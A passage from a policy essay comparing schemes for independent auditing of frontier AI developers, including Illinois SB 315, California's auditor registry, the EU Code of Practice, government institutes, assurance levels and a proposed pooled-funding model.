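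The penalties are also modest. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more than the audit would have cost. Bad publicity and the higher fine for a second offence would probably deter it more than the first fine.

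Developers could eventually follow a federal standard instead of Illinois's version of these duties. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. The White House Accord does not appear to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

### California's approved auditors

California has concentrated on the auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

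SB 813 adds a more selective status, called independent verification organisation. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for granting it. The agency must also work out how to suspend or remove an organisation for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a false statement or poor cybersecurity.

These organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fees can't depend on the result. They also shouldn't depend on those companies for their operations or management. An evaluator that relies on a developer's free computing power for its research might struggle to meet that condition. Each organisation has to report changes in its funding every year, so the public may learn more about who supports evaluators than it does now from voluntary disclosures.

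In the bill's earliest version, a developer whose model had been certified could use the certificate as a defence if the model injured someone. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Legislators dropped both ideas, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

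The early versions would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. The final version reduces both incentives. Given the experience with credit ratings, this was probably the right choice as long as developers pick their own assessors.

Legislators also dropped plans for a state commission that would have published two sets of standards. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a minimum standard based on legal requirements and an "advanced" standard for systems that substantially exceeded them. The advanced standard might have given developers a reason to keep improving after they met the minimum, although they could have learned to game it too.

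Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. A developer could hire an organisation approved by California, which does not itself require audits, but neither law requires this. If Illinois accepted only approved auditors, the two laws together would be much stronger. Even then, someone would have to re-check the auditors' work, as in the Gujarat trial.

### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

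The EU's Code of Practice deals more directly with model testing. A developer that signs it promises to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the developer searched for evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable.

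The second exception is understandable when so few people can do the work. But a developer that offers too little time or access may find that no good evaluator applies. The Code requires the developer to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a weak check because the developer makes that decision itself.

The Code's terms for outside research after a model's release are better. Developers promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, and not to contaminate the evaluators' tests by training on them without permission. They also promise not to retaliate legally against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

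Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than under the Illinois law. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers risk only some criticism if they refuse METR access, but refusing the Commission can lead to a fine.

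### Government evaluators

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither has to win contracts from developers. Their staff can also use secret government knowledge, for instance about nuclear weapons. But like private evaluators, both need developers' consent to test models before release.

Government institutes are also exposed to politics. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The Trump administration also told the American institute, CAISI, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This creates a conflict of interest that no private evaluator has, because if CAISI found that an American model was dangerous, it would be helping the foreign regulators it is supposed to resist.

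In 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less secure and less capable than American ones. The findings may well be right, but readers would have more reason to trust them if CAISI published equally detailed criticism of American models.

A legal right to test models would end evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill, but it would not remove political pressure. Governments could reduce that pressure by giving an institute a multi-year budget, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss, and a duty to publish at least a summary of every evaluation. Joint tests by two countries also help, since one government would have trouble suppressing a finding that the other had.

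### Four levels of assurance

Neither the Accord nor the state laws specify how thorough an audit should be. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by Brundage and colleagues, tries to fill this gap with four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Each level requires more access than the last. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss | Estimated cost |
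|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; several versions of a model and a few private documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in documents | Deliberate concealment, or practice that differs from the paperwork | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal safety documents, test records and interviews with staff | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
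| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring system itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

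Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of advanced models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is meant for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

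If audit reports had to state the audit's level, readers would know how much the auditor had taken on trust. A level 1 auditor who finds no problem in three weeks has learned little about the company as a whole, but a press release could easily suggest otherwise.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can be right about the system it examined and wrong about the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways for this to happen:

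- The auditor examines the best-behaved model, while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together.
- The public product is secure, but thieves can reach the model through poorly protected research systems.

Who selects the systems an auditor examines matters more than how many the auditor sees. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of its models, and monitoring doesn't work on one of them. An auditor who examines five at random has a 25% chance of finding the fault, but if the developer picks the five, the chance may be zero.

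Auditors therefore need access to more than the model on sale. Brundage and colleagues want them to be able to examine versions without safeguards, incident reports, minutes of meetings and records of how the company used its computing power, which can reveal an undisclosed large training run. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. That rule would be easy to adopt and would give a developer with something to hide less reason to withhold information.

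To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Lead auditors shouldn't directly own shares in the company they audit. Auditing firms should also avoid relying heavily on one client, and in other fields the limit is often 10% or 15% of annual fees. Those limits would be difficult to meet in AI. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from six developers would get about 17% from each, which is more than either limit allows. It would need other kinds of clients or other funding.

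Level 3 audits would need another source of funding, because the developer could not pay the auditor at all. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways to pay by the end of 2026. Anthropic's decision to pay Accenture directly suggests there has been little progress.

### How to avoid a checklist

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods and measures of success. Auditors should also be able to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. They warn that a narrow audit can let a company keep a commitment in form but not in substance. The usual way to make audits consistent, giving every auditor the same list of questions, also tells developers what to prepare for.

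They also want auditors to register their main questions and success criteria before they see any results. An auditor could still have freedom to investigate if it tested the registered claims, kept part of its time for open-ended work, and reported the two separately. Registration stops the auditor from quietly dropping a bad result, and the open-ended part is hard for developers to prepare for.

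Audit conclusions should also expire. A company's management structure may need a review only once or twice a year, but a new model or a serious incident should trigger one immediately. Automated monitoring can cover smaller changes to a product. If a developer turned off a safeguard that a certificate depended on, the certificate would lapse until somebody checked again.

This is the most complete of the proposals, and it takes both failures seriously, but it is still a proposal. Nobody has shown that developers who undergo level 2 audits become safer than those who don't. Some of the people who worked on the paper also belong to organisations that could win business from more auditing, including Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the field well for the same reason. (Taking part in the paper didn't mean endorsing all of it.)

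### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

None of the laws stops a developer from hiring its own evaluator. A pooled system could do so by adapting Gujarat's random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks. Every large developer would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. For each audit, an outside body would choose an evaluator at random from those on its approved list who have no conflict of interest. The evaluator would report to that body as well as to the developer.

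If six developers each needed a $2 million audit, the fund would have to raise $12 million a year, plus the cost of re-checks. An Illinois agency will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering SB 315, so legislators could extend that charge to cover the audits.

The fee would have to be compulsory. If developers could leave the pool when they disliked a report, evaluators would have a new reason to be lenient, because each departure would reduce funding for all of them. A pool of voluntary donations would avoid this problem but might depend on the few donors who already support much of the field.

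Random assignment also helps a little with the first failure, because a developer that doesn't know which evaluator is coming can't prepare for that evaluator's favourite tests. The benefit would be small with only two or three evaluators to draw from. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from other organisations, which would allow a large accounting or testing firm to lead an audit without knowing everything about AI. More firms could then be included in the draw, but the body would have to check the specialists for conflicts of interest too.

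Evaluators should probably be approved separately for each subject, because an organisation that is good at testing biological knowledge may know nothing about a company's computer security. Brundage and colleagues recommend different levels of certification and separate endorsements for specialties. But if the requirements become too expensive to meet, they could shut out small nonprofits and leave only firms with large consulting businesses, which tend to have more conflicts of interest.

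### Uninvited researchers and staff who talk

Some of the most independent evaluators have no contract with the developer to evaluate its models. A university researcher can open an ordinary account, try to make a model misbehave and publish the results. But developers' terms of use often forbid such attempts, so the researcher risks losing the account or being sued.

A safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours that depend on good practice and don't excuse people who cause real harm. The EU Code already contains a version for evaluators. Extending it to any competent researcher would be one of the easiest reforms, although it wouldn't give anyone access to a company's internal information.

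Employees can see what happens inside a developer, but the new laws protect them unevenly. Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, developers can't punish safety staff for telling state or federal authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the Act. The same protection covers reports to their managers or to certain colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to the company's auditor. An engineer who told the auditor that a safety test had been faked might have to rely on other whistleblower laws. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

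This omission is strange in a law that relies on auditors, and legislators could fix it by adding auditors to the list. They should also protect routine, honest answers to an auditor's questions, because an employee may not know whether a fact is evidence of serious danger until the auditor has compared it with other facts. Such a rule might have helped the two former OpenAI employees who blame their dismissal on contact with evaluators, if their account is right. It would not have to protect employees who leak trade secrets to the public.

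### Objections to compulsory audits

The cost of audits looks manageable for the companies these laws cover. For a developer with just over $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of revenue, and a continuous audit at $5 million a year would cost about 1%. The demand on senior researchers' time may be a larger burden than the fee. But an audit would be useful if it revealed that a developer needs weeks to find its own test records.

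Leaks are a more serious worry. At least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Every auditor is another person a spy could target. To reduce the risk, developers can keep most of the material on their premises, and auditors can face penalties for mishandling it. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has also worked with Anthropic and the UK institute to test a system that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation. So far it has worked only on small AI systems that weren't in commercial use.

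There may also be too few auditors by 2028. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, Illinois left the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. If the field isn't ready by then, developers will hire whoever is available, and weak audits could become normal. One answer is to have ordinary auditors check whether a company kept its records and followed its procedures, so that the scarce specialists can focus on judging whether a model is dangerous.

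Audits need not delay releases much, but an audit that never delays a release may not prevent much harm. Illinois's annual audit isn't tied to model launches, so the public could use a dangerous model for most of a year before an auditor looked at it. Auditing the company throughout the year would be quicker than reviewing every model from scratch, because only the new model would need testing before release. A delay of twenty business days, the period the AEF-1 standard treats as a common minimum, seems reasonable for a system that hundreds of millions of people may use.

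The hardest objection to having one agency choose and pay every evaluator is that a developer would only need to influence that agency. California's law already gives engineers from competing AI companies a place in the working groups that advise on standards. Rivals may stop one another from writing rules that favour a single company, but they all gain from rules that are easy to satisfy. Politicians could also push the agency to approve models faster or to be harsher on companies they dislike.

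No design fully removes the risk of capture. It would help to have one body assign evaluators and another inspect their work, and to publish the results of each draw. Indexes, journalists and uninvited researchers should also stay outside the system, so that a captured agency can't silence everyone. Even so, a single agency is easier to watch than a dozen private contracts that nobody outside the companies can read.

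### The designs compared

The table omits California's laws because they provide for approved auditors but don't require audits. The last column assumes a pool backed by a law that gives evaluators access and a right to publish. Without such a law, a pool would mainly change who pays.

| Question | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | UK and US institutes | Compulsory pool |
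|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | The developer | Governments, if the developer agrees | An outside body |
| Who pays? | Not specified | The developer | Not specified | Taxpayers | All large developers |
| Who controls access? | The developer | The law, with security limits set by the developer | The developer, within set terms | The developer | The law |
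| Who controls publication? | The developer | The developer, within set grounds for redaction | Evaluators after release, usually with a short delay | Governments, under agreements with developers | The evaluator, apart from narrow redactions |
| Who can act on the result? | The developer's board | The state attorney general | The European Commission | Mostly the developer | A regulator |
| Does it stop criteria from becoming mere targets? | No | Very little | Partly, by protecting tests from training | Partly, if tests stay secret | Partly, if evaluators and tests are hard to predict |
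| Does it free the evaluator to report? | No | Partly | Mostly after release | From commercial pressure, but not political pressure | Mostly, unless someone captures the body |
| Status in December 2026 | Signed, voluntary | Law; audits start in 2028 | In use; the Commission can fine providers under the AI Act | Operating | Proposal |
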